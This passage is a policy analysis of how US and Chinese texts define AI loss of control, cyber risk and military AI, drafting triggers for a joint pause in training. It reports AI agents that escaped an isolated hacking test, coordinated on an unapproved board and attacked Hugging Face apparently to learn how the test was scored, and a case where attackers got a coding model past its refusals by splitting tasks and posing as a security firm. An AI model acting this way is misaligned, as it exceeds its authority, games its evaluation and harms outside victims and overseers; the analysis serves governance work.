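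His reading fits the new principle, which mentions threats to human "survival and development", but it overstates how new the subject was, since the 2024 edition already included AI that tries to seize control. Sheehan and Singer caution that explainers like his show what influential scholars think the document means but are an imperfect guide to what regulators will do with it.

A more sceptical reading is that Chinese officials may sincerely fear a runaway system and still want to prevent it partly to protect their own authority. Sheehan and Singer list among the Communist Party's fears that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control", alongside its worries about the information environment, work and education.

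The two kinds of control do not always coincide. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer and asks it for banned political writing has full control of the model, but the party does not. A surveillance system that follows a ministry's orders is under party control even if the people it watches cannot challenge it. If an agent copies itself to servers against its owner's wishes, both the owner and the party have lost control of it, as has any other government. An agreement limited to such cases would not require Washington to accept Beijing's view of who should control AI.

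Chinese commentary often mixes the two meanings. Wang, for example, says the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, without separating them. Officials also use "safe, reliable, and controllable" as a stock phrase for technology in general. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* finds a hint of concern about loss of control in an essay that repeats the phrase, but the phrase is so common that using it is weak evidence that an author has runaway AI in mind.

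### The four tests applied

The table applies the four tests to each meaning, using current texts where possible. The Chinese texts include the May 2026 policy on agents because Framework 3.0 has replaced the editions that contain the passages above.

| Meaning | Named by both? | Same path to harm? | Observable sign? | Duty to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Yes | Only in part: China regulates services across society, the US mainly what its security agencies use | Yes, but a tolerable error rate depends on the use | In China, to detect and interrupt agents' improper behaviour |
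| Evasion | Weakly, through "alignment" in the accord | Unclear | Only indirect, from tests | None |
| Expansion | Yes in China's frameworks; only as unintended hacking in the US | Yes for hacking, unclear for seeking power | Yes, an intrusion or a copy | Covered in China where agents are involved |
| Delegation | China only, as a principle | No | None | None |

Delegation is the easiest to set aside. The Action Plan calls for a "try-first" culture of AI adoption across American industry, and China's AI+ Plan aims to spread AI throughout its economy and government. Neither government would accept a pause because people had started to rely on the technology they were told to adopt. (Military decisions are an exception, and both governments treat human control there separately.)

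In Framework 2.0, TC260 recommends that developers regularly test whether a model could create a risk of technical loss of control. This is the closest thing to a Chinese testing duty. The English text in Tsinghua CISS's glossary says developers "will be required" to run these tests, but the Chinese sentence there has no word for "required". An American negotiator who relied on the English would mistake the recommendation for a rule.

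### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability, and moved to contain them. OpenAI gave its account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

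METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack. METR judged that the attack was aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, and less at stealing the answers.

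Whether this was loss of control is debatable. OpenAI had not asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and it didn't know they had done so until a week after the attack ended. The agents therefore acted without authority, even though they were trying to do better on a hacking test. One could argue that they did what OpenAI asked and that the real failure was a poorly sealed test environment, but that only explains how the attack was possible.

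Under the definition used here, the harder question is whether people could readily have stopped the agents. OpenAI contained them once it knew about the attack, which suggests that people could. But people have to notice an attack before they can stop it, so a one-click control like the one TC260 recommends would have made no difference between 11 and 13 July unless someone had been watching. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes between deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Going by the ordinary meaning of those terms, the attack was at most a bounded loss of control, because OpenAI regained control.

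| Text | Would the attack count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | If the agents deceived people or hid their actions | The clause describes a model's ability to evade oversight |
| AI 600-1 | No | It would be an information security problem |
| Action Plan | Not as loss of control | It would show that AI is unpredictable and that models pose cyber risks |
| Framework 1.0 | In part | Breaking into outside systems resembles acquiring resources, but is far from seizing power |
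| Framework 2.0 | In part under the risk entry, yes under the principle | The principle requires AI to stay under human control at all times |
| China's policy on agents, May 2026 | Yes | Agents behaved improperly and the developer failed to interrupt them |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes | The companies must monitor unintended hacking |

The two newest texts, one from each country, match most clearly. The companies signed the accord two months after the attack, so its wording is less of a coincidence than it looks. Still, both governments now have a current text that would cover the same event, which was not true when the Action Plan and Framework 2.0 were their latest statements.

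The case also shows a problem with applying older legal ideas of control to AI. In the glossary from Tsinghua CISS, the military law scholar Li Qiang suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has *overall control* if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. It has *effective control* over particular acts only if it directly ordered them.

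OpenAI arguably had overall control of the agents because it trained them, equipped them and organised the test, but it lacked effective control because it didn't order them to attack Hugging Face. A trigger for a pause based on Li's overall control test would therefore probably not have applied to the attack, while one based on the effective control test would have. But lawyers use these tests to decide who is responsible for an act, so a developer could cite the effective control test to argue that it isn't liable for anything its agents did without orders. A treaty would have to state that loss of control can trigger a pause without relieving the developer of responsibility.

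### Why an event is easier to agree on than a tendency

Governments could tie a pause to a *measured tendency*, such as the share of test runs in which a model acts against its instructions. Such a measurement can miss rare violations even if both sides test in good faith. Suppose a model violates its instructions in one of every 1,000 runs on average. Evaluators who carry out 300 runs have about a 74 percent chance of seeing no violation. If customers then run the model a million times a day, it will violate its instructions about 1,000 times a day.

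More runs would reduce this error, but the two governments would also have to agree on what the model is asked to do, which tools it has and what counts as a violation, because changing any of these can change the rate. A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. AI Safety in China reported in May 2026 that Concordia AI's monitoring platform showed safeguards against misuse improving but loss-of-control safety stagnating. Such a trend is useful to researchers, but a government that disliked it could choose other tests and publish a different result. Chinese researchers have also tried to measure how readily agents copy themselves, which is a narrower and better defined target.

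An event like the one at Hugging Face has a victim outside the developer's company who can report it. Unauthorised access to computers is also already a crime in both countries. METR had to study the agents' behaviour closely to explain the attack, but a trigger would only require showing that the intrusion took place without anyone's permission, not what the agents were trying to achieve.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly recommends focusing on conditions outside the model: where an AI system is deployed, what opportunities it has to affect the world (its *affordances*) and what its operator has authorised it to do (its *permissions*). Permissions are particularly useful to a treaty because an operator can write them down before the system starts, and an inspector can later compare them with what the system did.

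### A trigger for unauthorised expansion

The following draft uses the part of "loss of control" where the two governments are closest. Both would order their developers to stop training runs above an agreed size if all these conditions were met:

- an AI system entered computers that its operator did not own or rent, or placed copies of itself there, without the owner's permission
- no person had instructed it to do so
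- the activity lasted more than 24 hours before the operator stopped it

Training could resume when inspectors from both countries agreed that the operator had found the cause and that other developers had checked their own systems for it.

The Hugging Face attack would have met these conditions. It spanned three calendar days, so it lasted more than 24 hours, and OpenAI did not stop it in that time. It would not have counted if the threshold were 72 hours. The threshold therefore matters as much as the definition, and negotiators would have to choose it knowing which past incidents it would include. They would also have to count the agents an operator runs together as one system. Otherwise, the developer could claim that the attack was 700 short intrusions, none of which lasted long enough to count.

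A pause could start only after someone had identified the source. In the Hugging Face case, this happened a week after the attack ended, and METR's independent account came 44 days after the attack. The governments could order a short provisional pause when a developer admits that its agents were probably responsible, then extend or end it when investigators report. The first notice could be sent through the incident channel of September 2026.

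One weakness of the trigger is that it rewards companies for not disclosing attacks. OpenAI published its report, and an American company had already disclosed the attack. If a Chinese developer's agents attacked a Chinese company, the US government might never learn of it, so American companies could pause more often because they were more open. Requiring victims to report intrusions to both governments would help, although the Chinese government would probably resist telling the US about weaknesses in Chinese networks.

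The condition about human instructions also gives a developer a reason to claim that an employee ordered the attack. The claim could avoid a pause, but the developer would be admitting to a crime. A rival government could also steal a model, direct it at a target and make the attack look spontaneous to stop the other side's training. Inspectors would need the operator's records of what people told the agents to do, and companies would want strict limits on who saw those records.

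The loss-of-control trigger meets the requirement for an observable sign more easily than the weapons trigger, which depends on months of laboratory work. It meets the requirements on naming and on the path to harm only for unauthorised hacking by AI systems. No current US text covers self-copying, so that part of the draft would be new to American policy. The trigger would still not cover AI systems that evade control without an intrusion, or people gradually handing decisions over to AI.

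Neither government requires developers to pause training after such an event. China's policy on agents comes closest, but it covers how developers handle misbehaving agents, not whether they continue training. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). No US rule required that pause or set conditions for ending it, and no Chinese developer had to do the same.

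## Cyberattacks

The attack on Hugging Face was both a hacking incident and a loss of control. People direct most AI-assisted attacks, and both governments wrote about human attackers well before they wrote about runaway AI agents. Cyberattacks appear in nearly every text compared here, and testers can measure a model's hacking ability much faster than its ability to help with biological weapons. Cyberattacks would be the easiest category to turn into a trigger if the two governments did not accuse each other of hacking.

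### Powerful attacks and easy attacks

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend, and *exploiting* it means using it, for example to break in. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register, covers models that enable "powerful offensive cyber operations" by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically. Automation matters because few people can find serious flaws, while a model could search thousands of programs at once.

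TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) covers cyberattacks in two entries. The one on dual-use technology nearly copies Biden's clause and places cyberattacks alongside nuclear and biological weapons. The one on cyberspace lists routine attack tasks: finding flaws, cracking passwords, writing malicious code, scanning networks, sending phishing emails and tricking people into giving access. TC260 warns that these uses "lower the threshold for cyberattacks". NIST's entry on information security in AI 600-1 similarly warns of lower barriers to hacking, malware and phishing.

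The US and Chinese texts therefore name the same two dangers: a model that can defeat well-defended targets, and a model that lets many more people carry out ordinary attacks. A trigger would need a different threshold for each. Chatbots have been able to write convincing phishing emails for years, so a trigger based on ordinary attacks becoming easier would have been met the day the agreement took effect.

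In the first edition, TC260's proposals for cyberspace risks are to protect models from tampering and control how they output sensitive data. Neither measure stops a user from hacking someone else. TC260 also recommends removing features that people might abuse, which is the closest it comes to limiting such use, but it lists this under real-world risks.

Framework 2.0 adds the risk, noted by Sheehan and Singer, that criminals will train "malicious models" from open ones. A criminal can download a model, train it further on attack code, and remove its refusals. In the collection by Lu and colleagues, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, proposes that developers decide which capabilities to release openly, allowing general reasoning and coding help but restricting models with proven abilities in CBRN weapons or advanced deception. That line is hard to draw for hacking, because finding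 a flaw, even to repair it, is much of an attacker's work.

The US federal government wrote in its 2025 Action Plan that AI will become more useful for both "cyber offense and defense", and proposed a centre for sharing information on AI threats to critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive noted in July 2025 that this would be the first such centre not tied to one industry, but questioned whether agencies could carry out the plan after losing so many staff.

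Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that finds vulnerabilities and coordinates repairs. It also directs federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate.

The US government wants defenders to have models whose cyber capabilities would trigger a pause. A pause would delay better defensive tools, but it would also give defenders time to fix the flaws that existing models have found before a stronger model finds more. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly system owners install fixes, and small hospitals and utilities are often slow.

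### Three attackers

The attacker could be a criminal or other non-state group, a state, or an AI agent acting without authorisation. The table shows which of these attackers each text covers.

| Text | Criminals and other non-state groups | States | Agent acting without authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (revoked) | Clause fits any attacker | Clause fits any attacker | Separate clause on evading control |
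| AI 600-1 | Entry fits any attacker | Entry fits any attacker | No |
| Action Plan | Yes, as "malicious cyber actors" | Yes, as foreign adversaries | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes, in a section on prosecutions | Yes, as adversaries who steal technology | No, only agents that a person employs |
| White House accord | Cyber risks in general | Cyber risks in general | Yes, as unintended hacking |
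| Global AI Governance Initiative | Yes, as terrorists, extremists and organised crime | Not in the passage on misuse | No |
| Framework 1.0 | Entries fit any attacker | Entries fit any attacker | Only as AI that acquires outside resources |
| Framework 2.0 | Yes, as criminals who train malicious models | Not in the passage on open models | Principle of human control |

Both governments name criminals more plainly than any other attackers. Trump's order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including people "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". This section is hard to apply to an agent that attacks on its own initiative, because American hacking law generally punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally, and there may be no such person to charge. The accord fills part of this gap for the United States, as China's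 May 2026 policy on agents does for China.

The line between states and non-state groups is less clear than the table suggests. In a chapter of Lu and colleagues' collection, the military law scholar Li Qiang counts companies and loose alliances of hackers as non-state actors. He cites a report that many such groups joined cyber operations on both sides of the war in Ukraine. A government can encourage such a group, pay it or leave it alone, and then deny responsibility for what it does.

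### Measuring a hacker

To test how well an AI agent can hack, evaluators can build a copy of a company's network, plant flaws in it and record how far the agent gets. They can repeat the test hundreds of times a day, and it is usually obvious whether the agent got in.

An agreement would have to specify the tools, the time allowed and the number of attempts. Suppose an agent breaks into a test network in 10 percent of attempts. Over 20 independent attempts, it has about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker can often keep trying, so a test that flags only models that succeed in more than half of their attempts would miss a model that is already dangerous.

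Under the White House order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government systems, uses a secret test to decide which models count as covered frontier models. IAPS, an American AI policy think tank, noted that the order does not specify which factors will determine the threshold or how much of the decision will become public. Brianna Rosen, a research director at IAPS, also wanted the government to consider dangerous abilities outside cyber operations.

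Some secrecy is justified, because attackers could use a list of unrepaired flaws in real software. The two governments could avoid this problem by commissioning software solely for the test. Each could plant half of the flaws and keep its half secret until testing began, so that no developer could train a model on them beforehand.

The two governments would still find it difficult to agree on the result. Sheehan and Singer think China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind the American one, so Beijing might suspect that it was relying on American expertise. The test network would also have to be sealed off much better than the one from which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face.

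### Accusations in both directions

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which describes how attackers used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a few key decisions.

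The model also made mistakes, such as listing passwords as obtained when they did not work. Some outside security specialists complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details they needed to check its account. The report is good evidence that the company found serious misuse of its product, but outsiders mostly cannot verify the link to the Chinese state.

Beijing routinely responds to such American accusations by saying that China opposes hacking and acts against it under Chinese law. It also accuses the United States of hacking. In October 2025, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long-running attack on the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. The accusation did not depend on AI, but the NSA's director now decides which American models cross the cyber threshold, so a Chinese negotiator would be asked to trust a measurement by an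 agency that Beijing accuses of breaking into Chinese systems.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent repeated the American side of the argument a year later, in a CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. He argued that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

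The article does not identify the attackers. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so the users could be Chinese agents, criminals in any country or both. In Anthropic's case, the model was American and the alleged attackers were Chinese. An agreement that held each country responsible for its companies' models would make the United States responsible for that campaign, whereas one based on the attackers' nationality would make China responsible.

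Bessent's remedy is also the opposite of a pause, because if a technological lead is the best defence against Chinese hacking, then evidence of more of it is a reason to train AI models faster.

### GPT-6 Astra and a threshold already passed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. In the April 2025 edition, a model could reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice, a criterion close to the wording of Biden's order. It could reach Critical by, for example, planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

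In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. It confirmed that rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities.

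The step from High to Critical took 208 days. A trigger based on the official US or Chinese wording would probably have applied in February. If negotiators had then chosen the next level up, a model would have passed that too in less than seven months.

If both governments had agreed in the spring of 2026 to stop all training runs above a set size once any company's model reached Critical, they would have needed to decide whether suspicion was enough to trigger the pause. The pause would have begun on 7 August if it was, and on 1 September otherwise. OpenAI had kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold that summer and restarted it on 28 August. Under the stricter standard of proof, it would have had to stop the run again after four days.

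The pause would also have required Chinese developers to stop because of a model they had not built. OpenAI had rated the model itself, so the Chinese government could either trust an American company's rating or ask to test the model. The US government would have been reluctant to let China test the most capable hacking system an American company had ever made. The Chinese government would also have noticed that the pause preserved an American lead.

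Stopping training would not have removed Astra, whose release was a separate decision. To restrict Astra, the agreement would have needed another clause on who could use models at its level, and the two governments would have had to agree on whether that included American security agencies.

OpenAI's policy came closer to a duty than anything in the official texts. The April 2025 edition committed the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the company could decide for itself when they were adequate, and it went ahead with a limited release. Under a joint trigger, that decision would not have been the company's to make.

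Negotiators could instead base the condition on access, applying it when anyone could obtain a Critical model without effective safeguards, through theft or an open release. This would address TC260's concern about malicious models and the American concern about stolen technology, and Astra's limited release would not have met the condition. But it would put most of the burden on companies that publish their models' weights, and both governments encourage open models. A pause in training would also not recover a model that criminals had already copied.

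### Criminals and runaway agents

Talks that leave out state hacking avoid a subject neither government would discuss honestly. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at Tsinghua CISS, argues in Lu and colleagues' collection that misuse by non-state groups suits US-Chinese cooperation because both countries face the same threat, the subject is fairly technical, and the aim is to restrict dangerous uses without restricting the other side's AI development. Another contributor, Qi Haotian of Peking University, suggests starting with narrow cases such as AI-assisted intrusion into critical infrastructure, financial systems or medical networks.

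The official texts on cyberattacks by criminals pass the tests on naming and on the path to harm. Trump's order and the 2023 Chinese initiative are both current, although a negotiator should check how Framework 3.0 words the risk. A usable sign is harder to find, because AI systems have already passed a capability threshold set at the level of the official wording, and an actual attack reveals the attacker's identity slowly, if at all. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, warns in the same collection that non-state groups could stage false-flag operations, attacks made to look like someone else's work. A state could do the same, or disguise its own attack as the work of criminals.

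Treating cyberattacks as crime is a sound basis for joint investigations and shared warnings, but a poor one for stopping AI training. Existing duties concern policing and reporting. Trump's order calls for prosecutions, and China issued rules in 2025 on how to grade and report cybersecurity incidents. Under Section 3, the American order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing of new models, including their development, so a mandatory pause in training would need a different legal basis. Zheng's argument would not support a pause either, because it depends on leaving each country free to develop AI.

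Attacks by runaway agents do better on the first three tests, as the Hugging Face case showed. Unlike a capability threshold, an intrusion that no person ordered also remains a valid sign as models improve. Investigators still have to trace the attack to its source, but a developer has less reason than a spy agency to hide its records. This narrower category still fails the fourth test because neither government requires a pause after such an attack.

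The trigger would also have a gap that neither side is likely to close. If an intelligence service lost control of an AI agent during a secret operation, its government would have to admit to the operation to report the accident. In practice, the trigger would cover only agents run by companies and other civilian developers.

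## Military use and nuclear command

The official texts compared so far mostly concern criminals, companies and AI systems that act on their own. They contain little about secret intelligence operations or what either country's armed forces may do with AI. Both governments address military use of AI in other documents, and their leaders have reached two understandings about it, one on nuclear weapons in 2024 and one on major military actions in 2026.

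### Where the civilian texts stop

Biden's Executive Order 14110 left the governance of AI used "for military and intelligence purposes" to a later national security memorandum. TC260's Framework 1.0 has no such clause, but it also lists no risk from the armed forces' own use of AI. The nearest Chinese equivalent to the US clause is in the Cybersecurity Law, which leaves the protection of military networks to separate rules from the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces.

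In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and supported the other's. Both resolutions covered only AI systems "in the non-military domain".

Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls on countries, especially major ones, to take a "prudent and responsible" attitude to military AI, but doesn't describe what that would rule out. The Trump administration's Action Plan covers the armed forces, but mainly to speed up their adoption of AI. If negotiators based a trigger only on the civilian texts, each side could claim that AI training runs for its military were exempt.

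### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires such weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapons use force, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

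The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, which is a flexible standard. A person does not have to approve each shot, and the Pentagon can field a weapon that picks its own targets. Senior officials must normally review such a weapon before development starts and again before troops receive it. Some defensive weapons that an operator supervises are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent. The directive does not cover cyber tools. It also does not cover software that only recommends targets to an officer, which is where a language model is most likely to be useful today.

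Specialists still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed the lack of an agreed definition.

The framework issued with Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 (NSM-25) listed prohibited uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. They also could not remove a human from "actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This was the most specific American limit on AI in nuclear command.

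Trump replaced NSM-25 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. According to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), he also rescinded "associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework and its list of prohibited uses. The nuclear limit survives in a weaker form, as a statement of US policy with no penalty attached. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

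Trump also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The deadline fell on 3 September 2026. A negotiator should therefore treat the 2023 wording as the best-known American position, but not as settled.

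American experts disagree about how much the June memorandum changed. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to rights and existing law. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging weapons, sees more continuity than change. He points to the memorandum's emphasis on a human chain of command, with commanders responsible for using AI appropriately, but questions whether people will trust this White House to apply it.

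Holding a person responsible for a strike is a different safeguard from keeping a person in control of it. An army can hold a commander responsible for a strike that a machine selected and the commander had no time to stop.

The United States also wrote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023 and published in final form that November. Endorsing states agree to test military AI rigorously, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China has not. The final version dropped the February version's commitment to human control over nuclear decisions.

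The declaration has no legal force. It is a separate diplomatic text from NSM-25, so Trump's repeal of that memorandum did not cancel it, but it reflects Biden's policy more than Trump's.

### China's position papers

China's main text on military AI is a position paper that its diplomats submitted in December 2021 to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. They asked countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapon systems under human control at all times, with people able to suspend them at any moment.

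As written, that commitment is stronger than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" because it describes something an operator must be able to do. But the paper is a proposal to other states, and China has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09 that specifies which officers must review a Chinese weapon or what they may approve.

Chinese diplomats defined the weapons they would ban in a working paper of July 2022. An "unacceptable" autonomous weapon has five characteristics:

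- it is lethal
- it works without human intervention or control throughout its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills indiscriminately
- it learns by itself and can develop beyond human expectations

If a weapon must have all five, as the wording suggests, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to buy, because armies have little use for a weapon that they cannot stop and that may attack their own troops. In 2018 China also told a meeting under the same treaty that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. That distinction is a problem for a trigger, which has to limit development.

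The Chinese government's November 2025 white paper on arms control maintains this position. It calls for prudence and human control in military AI and supports negotiating a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons when conditions allow.

The United States has no official category of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons in the Chinese sense. In treaty talks, American diplomats have supported banning only weapons that cannot be used in line with existing laws of war. The table applies the two governments' definitions to four cases. The last column uses the American account of the understanding reached in Shenzhen in November 2026.

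| Case | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | China's 2022 criteria | Shenzhen, on the American account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches | Allowed, usually without senior review | Acceptable, because the sailor can stop it | Probably allowed |
| A drone searches an area, picks a vehicle and strikes it, but can be recalled | Allowed after senior review | Acceptable | Probably not a "major" action |
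| One order launches 1,000 such drones, with no recall | Needs senior review; might be approved | Breaks the demand for human control, but may not meet all five criteria | Arguably allowed, because a person gave the order |
| A system decides by itself to answer an attack with a missile barrage | Hard to reconcile with human judgment over force | Same as above | Not allowed |

Neither government's definition clearly prohibits the 1,000 drones, even though most people who worry about autonomous warfare would have an attack of that size in mind.

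### The military AI summits

Since 2023, governments have met at summits on the responsible use of AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. Each summit has produced a non-binding text.

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

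The text from The Hague was a short call to action that would have required little change from the US or Chinese government. The Seoul text was more detailed. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. The US and China are in the same position again, but only because neither signed.

The United States has similarly retreated in its votes at the United Nations. In December 2023 it voted for a General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, on which China abstained. In November 2025 the United States voted against a follow-up resolution in committee.

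### Nuclear weapons: Lima, November 2024

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's account. They also agreed that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. The two governments issued separate accounts rather than a joint statement, and China's also included the nuclear understanding.

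The understanding covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear command also includes satellites and radars that detect an attack, software that interprets their signals, communications that carry orders, and plans that list the available targets. AI could be used in any of these without making the final decision.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. If an AI system replaced officers like Petrov and sent its warnings straight to a national leader, the leader would still decide whether to fire. This would be consistent with the Lima wording, but it would have breached Biden's framework of the previous month, which protected the human role in "informing" the decision as well as in making it.

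The difference matters more when leaders have less time to decide. The Pentagon believes China is working towards the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before incoming warheads land. China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, but under this posture a false alarm could lead Beijing to do so in the belief that it was retaliating.

### Major military actions: Shenzhen, November 2026

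Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In his CNBC interview the next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. He put it in three ways, all quoted by The Straits Times:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

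These are different rules. The first covers every military decision, down to a single drone's choice of target. The other two cover only major actions, and the last applies only to launching them, so a machine could run the operation once a person had started it. Bessent was speaking in a television interview and may not have meant to distinguish between the rules, but a treaty lawyer would have to.

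No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. The public evidence for it is therefore the account of one American official, whose department does not run the armed forces.

Xinhua's official readout is more general. Xi says that China and the United States should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI security risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but he does not mention military use. This is Xi's proposal, and Xinhua does not list it among the points the two sides agreed on. The only remark on AI that Xinhua attributes to Trump is that super intelligence is an area for more cooperation, alongside farm products and energy.

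Rediff (2026) reported both versions without reconciling them. They are compatible, because AI that always remains under human control could not launch a war by itself. But Xi had used similar language at the White House in September, when Xinhua quoted him on keeping AI technology in general under human control. The November wording is therefore weak evidence that China accepted a specifically military limit. Beijing may have agreed to one in private and left it out of the readout, or Bessent may have given a general remark a military meaning.

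Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have at least minimal restrictions. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 in *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*.

At least four terms in Bessent's version are therefore open:

- *Major*: a strike on one warship might count, or only the start of a war.
- *Involved*: a person might approve each action, watch and intervene, or have given a general order days earlier.
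- *Military*: the word may or may not include cyber operations and the work of intelligence agencies.
- *SI*: the term might cover only advanced models or also older automated weapons, and the federal definition that Trump ordered was not due until late November.

"Involved" is the weakest of these. If a system proposes 1,000 targets a day and one officer must approve each during a ten-hour shift, the officer has 36 seconds per target. A human is involved in every decision but is unlikely to catch many mistakes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub made a similar point to VOA, warning that without defined limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure.

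In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". Asked about it, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

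Most of this doctrine could stay as it is after Shenzhen if monitoring counts as involvement. But if involvement means approval, the Pentagon, and presumably the Chinese military, would have to abandon some of their plans.

### The incentive to remove people

On 30 September 2026, six days after Trump and Xi met at the White House, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. A four-star officer will lead the command, which will have some of the powers of a separate military service, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The command is meant to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. Hegseth argued that war is changing faster than the Pentagon can buy equipment, and he wants to test new systems in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat.

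The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that it would be created about a year after the announcement, and that an interim project would prepare for it. In October, Hegseth added that each service would set up its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

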